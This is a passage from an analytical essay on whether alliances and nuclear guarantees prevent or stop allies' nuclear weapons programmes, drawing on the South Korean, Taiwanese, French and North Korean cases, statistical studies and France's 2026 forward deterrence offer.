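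Even so, American pressure did not end all of South Korea's suspicious nuclear work. Ladha finds that after the Americans discovered the programme, Park stopped trying to build an arsenal and sought nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb later. President Carter's withdrawal plan gave him another reason to want that ability. Lanoszka finds that South Korea was still breaching safeguards in the early 1980s. In 2004 the government disclosed to the IAEA that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium as recently as 2000. The amounts were far too small for a bomb, and the experiments don't prove that the country's leaders still wanted one.

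### Taiwan

Taiwan relied on the United States to deter an invasion by China. Lanoszka dates Taiwan's first nuclear weapons effort to 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test. He attributes Taiwan's interest in a bomb to President Nixon's courting of China in the early 1970s, which showed Taiwan's leaders that the alliance might not last. That can't fully explain their interest, because the effort began several years earlier.

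Ladha argues that Chiang Kai-shek and his son Chiang Ching-kuo aimed for latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons, instead of a working arsenal because they did not want to lose American support altogether. If so, the fear of abandonment limited Taiwan's nuclear ambitions before Washington had to intervene.

In 1976 and 1977 the United States demanded that Taiwan stop work on extracting plutonium and dismantle the equipment. Its main leverage was civilian nuclear cooperation, since Taiwan needed American fuel for its power reactors. Taiwan gave in. The American defence treaty with Taiwan ended in 1980, and Lanoszka lists a second Taiwanese weapons programme in 1987 and 1988. It collapsed after Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan dismantle the new facilities and shut down its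 research reactor.

By then the United States had no defence treaty with Taiwan that it could threaten to end. But Taiwan still depended on American arms and reactor fuel, and because of Chang it could no longer keep the programme secret. In the inequality, the probability of detection, d, had gone from uncertain to nearly 1, so every penalty counted almost in full.

The United States had more than one reason to keep Taiwan from getting a bomb. Lanoszka notes that the American wish for better relations with China strengthened the campaign against Taiwan's nuclear programme. That same policy towards China also frightened Taiwan.

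### The Soviet Union's allies

The Soviet Union had more direct ways to restrain its Warsaw Pact allies than threatening to leave. It kept control of the nuclear warheads and generally took back spent reactor fuel, which contains plutonium. In 1968 it led an invasion of Czechoslovakia to crush political reforms, so its allies had more reason to fear a Soviet invasion than a Soviet withdrawal.

Lanoszka counts only three Soviet allies that sought nuclear weapons: Romania, China and North Korea. Romania, the only one in the Warsaw Pact, never built a bomb. China and North Korea were under looser Soviet control, and both eventually built one. Moscow withdrew its help for China's programme around 1960, but China still tested a bomb in 1964. Alliances with Moscow restrained China and North Korea much less than Soviet control restrained Eastern Europe.

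Poland and East Germany feared a West German bomb more than they wanted bombs of their own, and they pressed Moscow to oppose any NATO arrangement that would bring West Germany closer to getting one.

### Why stopping a programme is harder than preventing one

Lanoszka concludes from cases like these that alliances are better at preventing nuclear programmes than at stopping them. A government that has started a programme has already accepted the risks, usually because it no longer trusts its protector. A threat to leave then confirms its fears. Lanoszka asks how threatening to abandon an ally can make it stop wanting a bomb if it wants one because it fears being abandoned.

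The inequality allows either outcome. In the example, the threat stopped an ally with a = 0.4. But if the threat also makes the ally trust its protector less, so that a falls to 0.3, the bomb is worth 70, the cost is 50 + 15 = 65, and the ally builds. Gerzhoy answers that the threat comes with a promise, and that a does not have to fall if the ally believes obeying will keep its protector. The two scholars therefore disagree about whether a protector that has just threatened to leave can make such a promise believable.

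The threat to leave is also hard to carry out. Ending a defence treaty is slow, and it may alarm other allies or encourage the enemy to attack. Lanoszka therefore thinks a protector does better to use the ally's economic and technological dependence, for example by cutting off the loans, equipment and materials it needs for nuclear power. The South Korean and Taiwanese cases support this view. West Germany was harder to pressure because it had a stronger economy.

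But the comparison between preventing and stopping may understate the effect of coercion, because allies that start a programme despite the risk of losing their protector are the ones that want a bomb most or fear the threat least. Coercion would look weak against this group even if it had kept many others from starting. Miller has argued that American pressure did discourage later programmes, once Washington had shown in South Korea and Taiwan that it would act. Lanoszka doubts this, because the United States kept both campaigns quiet to avoid alarming China and Japan, so other governments would not have learned from them.

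### Telling reassurance from coercion

A recent survey suggests that conditional threats raise allies' support for a bomb less than outright abandonment does. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 foreign policy experts and officials from sixteen European NATO countries rated their support for a national bomb on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined that the United States had refused outright to defend their country or had announced that it was pulling out its troops, and to 2.18 when they imagined that it would refuse to defend them unless they spent more on defence. They also thought their governments would be more likely to seek a bomb after outright abandonment than after a conditional threat.

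These are small differences in a small sample, and most respondents opposed a bomb even if the United States abandoned them. The results give Gerzhoy some support, because a threat that leaves the ally a way out seems to do less damage than leaving. But the threat in the survey was about defence spending, so the results don't show whether an American demand to end a nuclear programme would succeed.

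Another question in the same survey comes closer to separating the two explanations. Respondents chose from a list of reasons why their governments were not seeking nuclear weapons, which included the alliance with the United States and, separately, the risk that the United States would abandon a country that sought a bomb. Nearly half called the alliance the most important reason. The risk of abandonment was not among the three most common answers, which were the alliance, international norms and national identity. This suggests that allies held back because the alliance reassured them, at least in European countries with no weapons programme. The result is weak evidence about countries that had one, such as South Korea in 1975.

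For those countries, what happens after the programme stops is more informative. An ally that feels safe has no reason to continue in secret or try again later, while one that only fears getting caught may do both. By this test, Taiwan looks coerced. South Korea probably does too, though scientists may have run some of its later experiments out of curiosity.

The order of events is less helpful, because protectors tend to threaten and reassure at the same time, as Gerzhoy says they should. It would help more to find an ally that gave up its programme after only a threat or only a new promise of protection.

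Historians could also look for evidence of whether the ally's leaders, when they decided to stop, talked to one another about feeling safer or about what the Americans might do to them. Barzel's memo is valuable because it shows what one such leader chose to pass on. Such documents are rare, since Japan and South Korea still keep much of this history secret. Scholars therefore rely heavily on American archives, which contain better evidence of the threats American officials made than of how much those threats mattered. That probably makes coercion look more effective than it was.

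An ally may also use a nuclear programme to get more protection. Ladha finds that Japanese leaders feared losing their security treaty with the United States in 1970. They commissioned studies of whether Japan could build nuclear weapons, then leaked them to the Americans to help secure the treaty's extension. Lanoszka doubts that allies often bluff like this, because a hint clear enough for the protector to notice may also provoke the enemy. But when they do, an ally that drops its nuclear plans may have done so because it got the protection it wanted.

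Watching what allies do after a protector leaves would not show which explanation is right either. A protector that has left can no longer reassure its allies or threaten to abandon them, so both explanations predict that more allies would seek the bomb.

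## What statistical studies find about alliances and nuclear weapons programmes

Reassurance and coercion are hard to separate in case histories, but both imply that countries with a protector should seek nuclear weapons less often than similar countries without one. Political scientists have tested this by comparing many countries over several decades. Their results conflict, largely because so few countries have tried to build a bomb.

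### How the studies work

Each row in these studies' datasets is a country-year, so South Korea in 1974 and South Korea in 1975 are separate rows. The row records things like the country's income, its rivals and its recent military disputes. One column usually has a 1 if the country had a defence treaty with a nuclear-armed state and a 0 if it did not.

Another column records how far the country had got towards a bomb. According to Gartzke and Kroenig, the standard measures are whether a state explores, pursues, acquires or possesses nuclear weapons. Researchers then use regression to estimate how much an outcome, for example the chance of pursuit, differs between otherwise similar rows for protected and unprotected countries. Some use a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a country that has not yet started a programme will start one in a given year.

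These yearly chances are small, but they add up. A country with a 1 per cent chance of starting a programme each year has a 26 per cent chance of starting one within thirty years. If an alliance halves the yearly chance, the thirty-year chance falls to 14 per cent.

### What they find about alliances

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, divided the path to a weapon into three stages and applied hazard models to it. Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, used two stages, a weapons programme and possession of a weapon. According to Narang's (2014) review of this research in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, both teams found that a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state made a country less likely to acquire the bomb, but neither found a statistically significant link between pacts and pursuit of the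 bomb.

Taken at face value, this means allies start programmes about as often as other countries but finish fewer of them. That would fit Gerzhoy's view that protectors force allies to stop better than Lanoszka's view that alliances are better at preventing programmes than at stopping them. But a link can exist without being statistically significant, and the finding about acquisition is based on the ten or so countries that have ever built a deliverable weapon.

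Bleek and Lorber found a stronger effect ten years later. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, they combined regressions on many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees make recipients significantly less inclined to proliferate. Narang reports that the effect held for exploring, pursuing and acquiring nuclear weapons.

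Two other studies, Fuhrmann (2009) and Müller and Schmidt (2010), found instead that countries with guarantees were more likely to start a programme or acquire a weapon. Narang points out that Bleek and Lorber were the only ones in this group to make guarantees their main subject. The others included guarantees as one of many possible causes, or as a control variable in a study of something else.

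The estimate for a control variable can be hard to interpret. Suppose protectors tend to give their allies reactor technology, which makes a bomb easier to build. A model that holds technology constant will leave out this effect of the alliance, while a model that ignores technology will include it. The two estimates can both be correct because they measure different effects.

### Treaties, troops and deployed weapons

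A single variable for alliances does not distinguish a vague treaty from a large garrison. Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, separated three kinds of commitment: alliances, foreign troops on the ally's soil, and foreign nuclear weapons deployed there. Reiter found strong evidence that deployed nuclear weapons reduce an ally's motive to proliferate, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that troops do.

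This finding counts against Lanoszka's view that troops are a stronger sign of commitment than nuclear weapons. One possible defence is that protectors send troops to the allies in most danger, which are also the most likely to want a bomb. If so, troops could reassure these allies and still show no effect in a regression, because even more of them would have started nuclear programmes without the troops.

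The result for deployed weapons has its own selection problem, because a government can refuse to host them. Reiter argues that a threatened state may refuse if it fears that hosting them would draw it into a war. The hosts were therefore countries comfortable relying on another state's weapons, and they might have been less interested in having their own anyway.

Protectors also choose where to station their nuclear weapons. If the United States had deployed weapons mainly to stop allies from building their own, the hosts would have been unusually likely proliferators, and the regressions would understate the effect of deployments. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments*, studied deployments between 1945 and 2000 and found that protecting allies and projecting military power mattered a great deal, while non-proliferation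 played little role. This removes one source of bias, but another remains because hosts had to agree to take the weapons.

Even if Reiter is right, hosting American nuclear weapons does not by itself stop a country from seeking its own. South Korea and Taiwan both sought a bomb while American weapons were on their soil.

Narang looked instead at how governments design their alliances, using defence pacts from 1950 to 2001. Some pacts spell out when the protector must act, tie defence to other issues such as trade, or set up joint military institutions. Allies with more precise and institutionalised pacts spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The average effect of alliances may be so unstable because it mixes strong promises with weak ones. But governments that trust each other probably find it easier to agree on detailed pacts, so trust may explain part of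 the effect that Narang attributes to design.

### Why so few cases cause so much disagreement

According to Narang, the results conflict because researchers used different statistical methods on different countries and periods, and because most estimates were so imprecise that even a real effect could fail to reach significance.

A hypothetical example shows how serious the second problem is. A dataset of 150 countries over 50 years has 7,500 rows, but only seventeen countries ever launched a weapons programme in Bleek's chronology, so at most a few more than seventeen rows can contain the start of one. If a third of the rows belong to protected countries and protection made no difference, about six of the seventeen starts should fall in those rows.

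Now suppose that only three do. Protected countries would then be starting programmes at less than half the rate of the others, which would be a large effect. But luck alone would produce three or fewer starts among protected countries about 13 per cent of the time, so the result would miss the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance. If a historian then found that one of the three programmes had begun the year before the country's alliance, only two would remain. Luck would produce a result that low about 4 per cent of the time, so the effect would count as significant.

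Historians do revise the dates when nuclear programmes started and ended. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that these dates are ambiguous and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold for other plausible dates. They also think the studies overlook prestige and the power of bureaucracies. Scholars sometimes disagree about whether a country had a programme at all. Narang's introduction lists South Korea and Taiwan as allies that did not pursue nuclear weapons, largely because of their American alliances, but Bleek's data count South Korea as having pursued them, and Lanoszka lists two Taiwanese programmes.

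The alliance column has the same weakness. Rapp-Hooper (2015) argues in *Absolute Alliances* that no earlier study had defined a nuclear umbrella, though scholars often write about them. A researcher who counts every defence pact with a nuclear-armed state will list many more protected countries than one who requires some sign that the protector would use nuclear weapons.

### Bell's test of the whole literature

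Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, applied three tests to 31 variables that earlier studies had considered significant in explaining proliferation.

The first, extreme bounds analysis, tests whether a result depends on which other variables researchers include in a regression. They run the regression many times with different combinations of those variables. If the effect being studied keeps its direction and stays significant in nearly all of the regressions, the finding is robust. If the effect disappears when they add, for example, a measure of trade, the original result may have depended on which variables the researchers happened to include.

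In cross-validation, a researcher fits a model to part of the data and tests how well it predicts the rest. A model can fit past cases very closely by picking up accidents of history. The test reveals this because those accidents do not recur in the cases left out of the fitting.

For the third test, Bell used random forests, a machine learning method that builds many decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits the data into groups. This method can find combinations of factors that an ordinary regression misses because nobody specified them in advance. For example, an alliance might matter only for countries with a nuclear-armed rival.

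Fewer than half of the 31 variables strongly explained who had sought the bomb, and even fewer improved predictions. In *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, a reply to Bell, Solingen and Malnight call the results damning because no variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the models did little better than an extremely simple one.

Bell's results don't show that alliances have no effect, because with so few cases a real cause could easily fail all three tests. Solingen and Malnight stress that weak correlations do not rule a cause out. They also think many of the variables measure the wrong thing. For example, a measure of trade volume would miss President Park's decision to turn South Korea towards the world economy in 1964, because the country still traded very little then.

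The same objection applies to a column for defence treaties. South Korea has had one with the United States since the 1950s, so it would have a 1 in that column before, during and after its nuclear programme. The withdrawal of an American division alarmed Park in 1970 but did not change the treaty. A regression that uses only the treaty would therefore count South Korea as a protected country that sought the bomb anyway, although its history is some of the best evidence that allies respond to a loss of protection.

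Researchers also cannot simply add more years of data. Solingen and Malnight note that the observations are not independent, since a country that has a programme this year will probably have one next year. Older observations may also be a poor guide to the present. Kaplow trained models on successive periods of the nuclear age and tested them on others, and found that the causes of proliferation had shifted over time (*The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, 2024). An effect estimated from the 1960s might therefore not apply to the American allies now debating whether to acquire nuclear weapons.

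### Guarantees that follow programmes

Better data would not settle cause and effect, because threatened countries are the most likely both to have a protector and to want a bomb. Researchers try to correct for this selection effect by controlling for measures of threat, such as recent military disputes. But a long period without fighting may mean either that a country is safe or that its protector has deterred a dangerous enemy.

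A nuclear programme can also lead to a guarantee. Phillips, in *Securing guarantees*, argues that great powers respond to the threat of proliferation with sanctions where they can and stronger guarantees where they can't. Phillips also finds that a country's possession of nuclear weapons can cause a great power to tighten its commitment. The strongest guarantees would then appear in the data alongside the most worrying programmes, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the guarantees caused the programmes.

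Researchers often address this kind of problem by comparing each year's nuclear activity with the previous year's alliances. That helps only if governments react to what has already happened. If a government starts a programme because it expects to trade it for a better guarantee, the programme comes first even though the guarantee is the reason for it. The government may end its programme once it gets the guarantee, but other allies may learn from this to start their own.

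There is also a bias in the other direction, which makes alliances look more effective than they are. A government determined to have its own arsenal may avoid an alliance that would get in the way, and a protector may refuse a country that seems likely to cause trouble. Allies would then be less likely to seek nuclear weapons even without the alliance. Nobody knows which of these biases is largest, so even the direction of the overall error is uncertain.

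### A tally of the seven

Baker lists seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they were non-nuclear parties to the NPT. A simpler approach is to check whether each had a nuclear-armed protector at the time.

| State | Nuclear-armed protector during its programme? |
|---|---|
| Iraq | No guarantee; a 1972 friendship treaty with the Soviet Union |
| Syria | No; its Soviet backer had dissolved in 1991 |
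| Iran | No; the American alignment ended with the 1979 revolution |
| Yugoslavia | No; it was non-aligned |
| Libya | No |
| South Korea | Yes, the United States |
| North Korea | On paper, China, and the Soviet Union and then Russia until the 1990s |

Solingen, whom Narang quotes, counts Iraq and North Korea among the countries that superpower pacts failed to restrain. But Iraq's treaty with the Soviet Union only provided for consultation in a crisis and imposed no duty to fight, which makes it closer to a security assurance than a defence pact. In 1990 the Soviet Union voted for the UN resolution that authorised force against Iraq. North Korea did have defence pacts, signed with the Soviet Union and China in 1961. Its faith in them must have fallen when the Soviet Union recognised South Korea in 1990, and Russia later let its treaty lapse.

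Syria fits the alliance explanation fairly well. Narang cites evidence that Soviet commitments had earlier kept it from developing a bomb, and Israel destroyed a secret Syrian reactor sixteen years after the Soviet Union collapsed.

So one, two or three of the seven had a protector, depending on how strong a treaty commitment must be to count and how much the ally must believe it. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) also records informal alliances, which makes it even harder to decide which countries had a protector. Counting Taiwan would add another protected country. It ratified the NPT in 1970 and had an American defence treaty during its first programme, but the UN does not count it among the parties.

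### How the raw comparison misleads

About a fifth of the treaty's non-nuclear parties (37 of 186) are under a nuclear umbrella today. They include the 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons, as well as Japan, South Korea and Australia. The other five are Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Armenia, which have a defence pact with Russia called the Collective Security Treaty Organization, although Armenia froze its participation in 2024. A looser definition would also include the Philippines and the Latin American countries that have a collective defence treaty with the United States.

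If South Korea is the only protected country among the seven, one in 37 protected parties has pursued a bomb (2.7 per cent), compared with six of the other 149 (4 per cent), so protection seems to help a little. If North Korea also counts as protected, the figures become two in 38 (5.3 per cent) and five in 148 (3.4 per cent), and protection seems to do harm. Reclassifying one country reverses the result. The comparison is also crude because it matches programmes from several decades with today's alliances, and one of the seven countries, Yugoslavia, no longer exists.

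Even with perfect data this comparison would be misleading, because most of the unprotected parties never had a reason to want a bomb. Suppose there are 40 threatened countries, of which 30 have a protector, and 100 safe countries that have none. A threatened country has a 10 per cent chance of starting a programme, which an alliance cuts to 5 per cent, and a safe country has a 1 per cent chance. On average, the 30 allies will start 1.5 programmes, a rate of 5 per cent, and the other 110 countries (10 threatened and 100 safe) will start two, a rate of 1.8 per cent. Allies would seem almost three times as likely to seek a bomb, even though every alliance in this example halves the risk.

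A better comparison includes only threatened countries that could build a bomb. A list of them drawn up today might be shaped by hindsight, but McNamara's list of eight likely candidates dates from the early 1960s. None of the three under American protection built a bomb, while all of the four with no nuclear-armed protector did except Sweden. The eighth, China, could go in either group because it had a Soviet defence treaty but had fallen out with Moscow.

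McNamara left out Britain and France because they already had the bomb. Both belonged to NATO when they first tested a weapon, so leaving them out makes the alliance explanation look stronger. The next table shows how much these choices matter.

| Countries compared | Protected countries that built a bomb | Unprotected countries that built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara's eight, with China unprotected | 0 of 3 | 4 of 5 |
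| McNamara's eight, with China as a Soviet ally | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| The same, plus Britain and France | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |

Protected countries built the bomb less often in every version, a pattern the raw comparison could not show. But the gap shrinks from 80 percentage points to 25, and even the widest gap could arise by chance about one time in fourteen. The last row probably understates the case for alliances a little, since Britain decided to build its bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed. The eight countries also faced unequal threats, since West Germany had a Soviet army on its border and Australia faced nothing comparable.

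The same exercise gives no answer for the present, because there are almost no active weapons programmes to compare. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) estimates that perhaps 40 more countries are advanced enough to build nuclear weapons, many of them American allies or partners. But as of April 2024, Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, knew of no country actively developing a first nuclear weapon, with Iran as the most obvious possible exception.

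The next country to start a nuclear weapons programme may well be an American ally. Dalton (2026) names Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea among the allies with some public debate about acquiring a bomb. All four still have defence treaties with the United States, so they would look as well protected as ever in most of these datasets.

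## What allies do when they doubt their protector

If allies don't build nuclear weapons because they are protected, those that begin to doubt their protection should start weapons programmes. This prediction is hard to test because a worried ally has other options. It can build up nuclear latency, look for another protector, buy more conventional weapons, or bargain with its present protector for firmer commitments.

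Latency is attractive because the NPT allows most of it. It also leaves enemies less time to attack the unfinished programme if the ally later decides to build a bomb.

Conventional weapons give the ally another way to deter its enemy, which lowers V, the value of a bomb. According to *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026), the most concrete result so far of doubts about the American umbrella is the rapid spread of advanced conventional weapons, especially precision missiles, among European and Asian states. These weapons may reduce the demand for a bomb, but they would also make a later nuclear programme quicker, because the country would already have most of what it needs to deliver a warhead.

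Bargaining can look like the start of a nuclear weapons programme. An ally that wants more troops from its protector, or a say in nuclear planning, may talk openly about getting a bomb because doing so takes little effort and alarms the protector.

A second protector can make up for doubts about the first. In the earlier example, an ally whose protector threatened to leave started building once *a* fell to 0.3, because the bomb then added 70 and the expected loss from building it was 65. If another protector supplied another tenth of the bomb's value, the bomb would add only 60, and the ally would abstain again.

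### France built a bomb and kept its ally

France had an American guarantee through NATO from 1949, and its governments began preparing to build a bomb in the mid-1950s. In 1956 France invaded Egypt with Britain and Israel to regain control of the Suez Canal, and the Soviet Union responded with a nuclear threat. Dalton (2026), in *“Friendly” Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents*, recalls that the United States then used economic pressure to force its allies out. French leaders had good reason to conclude that the United States would not support them over interests it didn't share.

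A year later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which showed that Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Van Hooft says that Europeans then grew more afraid of being left alone. But France had already begun work on a bomb, so Sputnik at most strengthened the case for it. France tested its first weapon in February 1960. Its air force has been on continuous nuclear duty since 1964 and its submarines since 1972, according to the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française*.

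The United States had little leverage to stop France from getting nuclear weapons. American troops in West Germany stood between France and the Soviet army, so the United States could hardly stop protecting France without abandoning West Germany too. President Eisenhower was also unsure whether he wanted to stop France. Van Hooft notes that Eisenhower thought it fair for some allies to have nuclear weapons and hoped those weapons would let him bring American troops home. France left NATO's integrated military command in 1966 but stayed in the alliance, and by the 1970s the United States was secretly helping France with its nuclear weapons.

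France is a clear case of an ally building a bomb because it doubted its protector, but it did so in unusually easy conditions. The NPT did not exist when France built its weapons, and France joined only in 1992, as a nuclear-weapon state. An ally that copied France today would have to break Article II or withdraw from the treaty.

### North Korea

North Korea began building the reactor that produced its first plutonium around 1980, when it had defence treaties with the Soviet Union and China, so losing a protector can't explain why it started. It joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made joining a condition of supplying power reactors, but it put off its safeguards agreement until 1992.

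By then the Soviet alliance was collapsing. In September 1990 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, went to Pyongyang to say that Moscow would recognise South Korea. The North Koreans warned him that they would have to provide themselves with the weapons they had relied on the alliance for. They may have been bargaining, since they still hoped to change his mind. China recognised South Korea two years later but kept its treaty with the North.

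IAEA inspectors soon found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993, after the agency demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT. It suspended the notice in June, one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production, but the deal collapsed in late 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

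Lawyers still dispute whether the withdrawal was valid. Article X requires three months' notice, and North Korea argued that it had served all but one day of that in 1993. Critics reply that suspending the notice cancelled it, so the three months had to start again. On that view, North Korea would still have been out by April 2003 if its announcement met the article's other conditions, such as explaining which extraordinary events had forced it to leave. Some argue that a state that has already broken the treaty can't escape its obligations by withdrawing, though Article X contains no such rule. The other parties have avoided ruling on the withdrawal, so it remains unclear whether North Korea's nuclear tests breached the treaty or only its earlier cheating did.

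North Korea fits Debs and Monteiro's warning that weak protection may be worse than none. Its treaty with China, along with the artillery it had in range of Seoul, made an attack on its reactor very risky. But the treaty did not reassure North Korea enough to give up the programme. China could have threatened to abandon it, but the threat would have been hard to believe because a collapse on China's border would have been a disaster for China too.

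In June 2024 Russia signed a new defence treaty with North Korea, which kept its nuclear weapons. A new security guarantee does much less to prevent proliferation once the ally has nuclear weapons.

### France offers its neighbours more protection

Van Hooft attributes the present doubts about American protection to the end of American aid to Ukraine, threats to annex Greenland and to leave NATO, and the decision to go to war against Iran without telling allies. Under the Pentagon's 2026 defence strategy, the United States also expects European allies to take over most of their own conventional defence, though it keeps the nuclear umbrella.

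On 2 March 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered France's neighbours a closer connection to its nuclear force, an arrangement he called forward deterrence. He also announced an increase in French warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. France had about 290 warheads and will no longer publish the number.

The first partners were Britain, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden. Norway joined in May and Finland had joined by October. They can consult France on nuclear matters, take part in exercises and contribute conventional forces, and France may temporarily send them nuclear-capable Rafale jets. In the French Ministry for the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, minister Catherine Vautrin says partners will not acquire nuclear weapons or share in decisions about using them. Only the French president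 can order their use.

Some of this has already happened. In July a French Rafale fighter visited a German air base near Cologne (Höller, 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*). In October France and Britain held their first joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise (Ruitenberg, 2026, *France, UK carry out joint airborne nuclear-strike exercise for first time*). From 16 to 18 November, French Rafales flew with Swedish Gripen fighters in northern Sweden. No nuclear weapons were involved, according to the Swedish Armed Forces' *Excalibur*.

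Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) suggests that the offer is partly meant to discourage new national weapons programmes. In terms of the inequality, France is trying to raise *a* before it falls too far.

Forward deterrence may not add much to France's commitment to its allies. France already has a duty to help its NATO allies, and forward deterrence adds no promise to use nuclear weapons for them. France says its vital interests have a European dimension, but it has always left those interests vague. An adviser to Macron argues that France is more credible than the United States because it shares a continent with its partners. That is reasonable, but Poles can still ask whether a French president would risk Paris for Warsaw, much as the French once doubted that an American president would risk New York for Paris.

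The offer may also change after the French presidential election in spring 2027. In October the far-right politician Marine Le Pen was ahead in the polls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Journal says Macron kept the force entirely under French control partly to make the plan acceptable to Le Pen's party. French control might help the plan survive, but it also limits what partners can get from it. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, expects the process to take 10 to 15 years.

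### Talk and preparation in Europe

Government and opposition politicians in Poland, Germany, Sweden and Finland are asking whether their countries might eventually need nuclear options that don't depend on the United States or France. So far, SWP has found no technical preparations for a weapon in any of these countries.

Poland has gone furthest in public. Its prime minister, Donald Tusk, has raised the possibility of acquiring nuclear weapons, and in February its president, Karol Nawrocki, said the country should begin work on nuclear defences. In practice, Poland has sought more protection from its allies. Polish and French officials held the first meeting of a nuclear coordination group in July, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Poland and France launch nuclear umbrella talks*. In October the defence minister said Poland also planned to join American nuclear sharing, the Russian newspaper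 Kommersant reported in *В Польше заявили о намерении участвовать в ядерных программах США и Франции* (2026).

Poland could join without storing American bombs. Some of NATO's eastern members want approval for their aircraft, crews and bases to take part in nuclear missions without hosting the weapons. Hosting is controversial in Warsaw, where the president's office criticised the government in August for ruling it out, as Notes From Poland reported in *Polish president's office criticises government for rejecting hosting of allied nuclear weapons* (2026).

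Germany hosts American nuclear weapons, and it again renounced having its own in the 1990 treaty that allowed reunification. Sweden explored building a bomb during the Cold War but dropped the idea. Both countries could probably build a bomb, but that has been true for decades, so it isn't a sign of new intentions.

### Asia and the Gulf

South Korea's recent steps matter more because they would shorten the time it needs to build a bomb. In the 1970s, the United States made South Korea give up a French plutonium plant. It now allows South Korea to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from spent fuel for civilian purposes. It is also letting South Korea build nuclear-powered submarines and helping it find fuel for them.

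Submarine fuel creates a problem for inspectors, even though none of this involves designing a warhead. Standard safeguards agreements let a state, by arrangement with the IAEA, remove nuclear material from normal safeguards while using it to power a submarine. So South Korea could become much more capable of building a bomb without breaking any of its promises.

South Korea is also trying to get more from its protector. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised closer nuclear consultation and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Conservative South Korean newspapers attacked President Yoon Suk-yeol for giving up what they saw as a right to nuclear weapons. Three months earlier, Yoon had said publicly that the country might build them.

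Japan has long had enrichment and reprocessing facilities. Public debate about a bomb has grown, and so have nuclear consultations with Washington. But SWP sees no sign that the government plans to build one. For now, Japan is strengthening its conventional forces.

Saudi Arabia has no American defence treaty like Japan's or South Korea's, and it has looked for protection elsewhere. In 2025 it signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan that provides for joint deterrence. Neither country has made clear whether that deterrence includes Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan never joined the NPT, so Article I doesn't stop it from handing weapons over, but Article II bars Saudi Arabia from receiving them. Saudi Arabia has also started a civilian nuclear programme and kept open the option of enriching uranium. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that the country would get a bomb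 if Iran did.

The table separates what people in each country have said from what its government has done.

| Country | Talk of a national bomb | Main steps taken | Do the steps bring a bomb closer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Prime minister and president | Talks with France; plans to join nuclear sharing | No |
| Germany | Politicians in several parties | Joined the French initiative; hosted a Rafale | No |
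| Sweden | Politicians in several parties | Joined the French initiative; held a joint exercise | No |
| Finland | Politicians in several parties | Joined the French initiative | No |
| South Korea | A president, in 2023; wide public debate | Permission to enrich and reprocess; submarines | Yes, if it builds the plants |
| Japan | Growing public debate | Closer consultation; more conventional arms | Hardly; it was already close |
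| Saudi Arabia | Crown prince, if Iran gets a bomb | Pact with Pakistan; civilian programme | Possibly, if it enriches uranium |

The countries that debate nuclear weapons most openly aren't always the closest to being able to build them. Poland's leaders talk about getting a bomb more openly than Japan's do, but Japan could build one much sooner.

### Should some allies have the bomb?

Some American analysts think the United States should let certain allies build nuclear weapons, or even help them. This idea, called friendly proliferation, goes back to the 1950s and 1960s. Chevreuil (2026), in *Friendly Proliferation*, asked 42 people at American think tanks and universities how their professional circles saw it. Half said negatively, four said positively, fifteen described mixed or increasingly favourable views, and two said nobody discussed it. These answers are only a rough guide to opinion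 because they report what people hear from colleagues. Thirty of the 42 thought the idea was unlikely to become official policy.

Elbridge Colby, now a senior Pentagon official, once argued that balancing China might sometimes matter more than non-proliferation. Since taking office, he has said the United States would "strenuously oppose" allied proliferation, particularly in Europe.

Supporters think an ally's own bomb would deter an attack better than an American promise. An enemy may doubt that Washington would risk a nuclear war for Seoul, but it would find it harder to doubt that South Korea would use nuclear weapons to save itself. A second nuclear-armed government also complicates the enemy's planning. Supporters add that the United States could then spend less on defending allies, or concentrate on China, and that some allies will get the bomb whatever Washington does.

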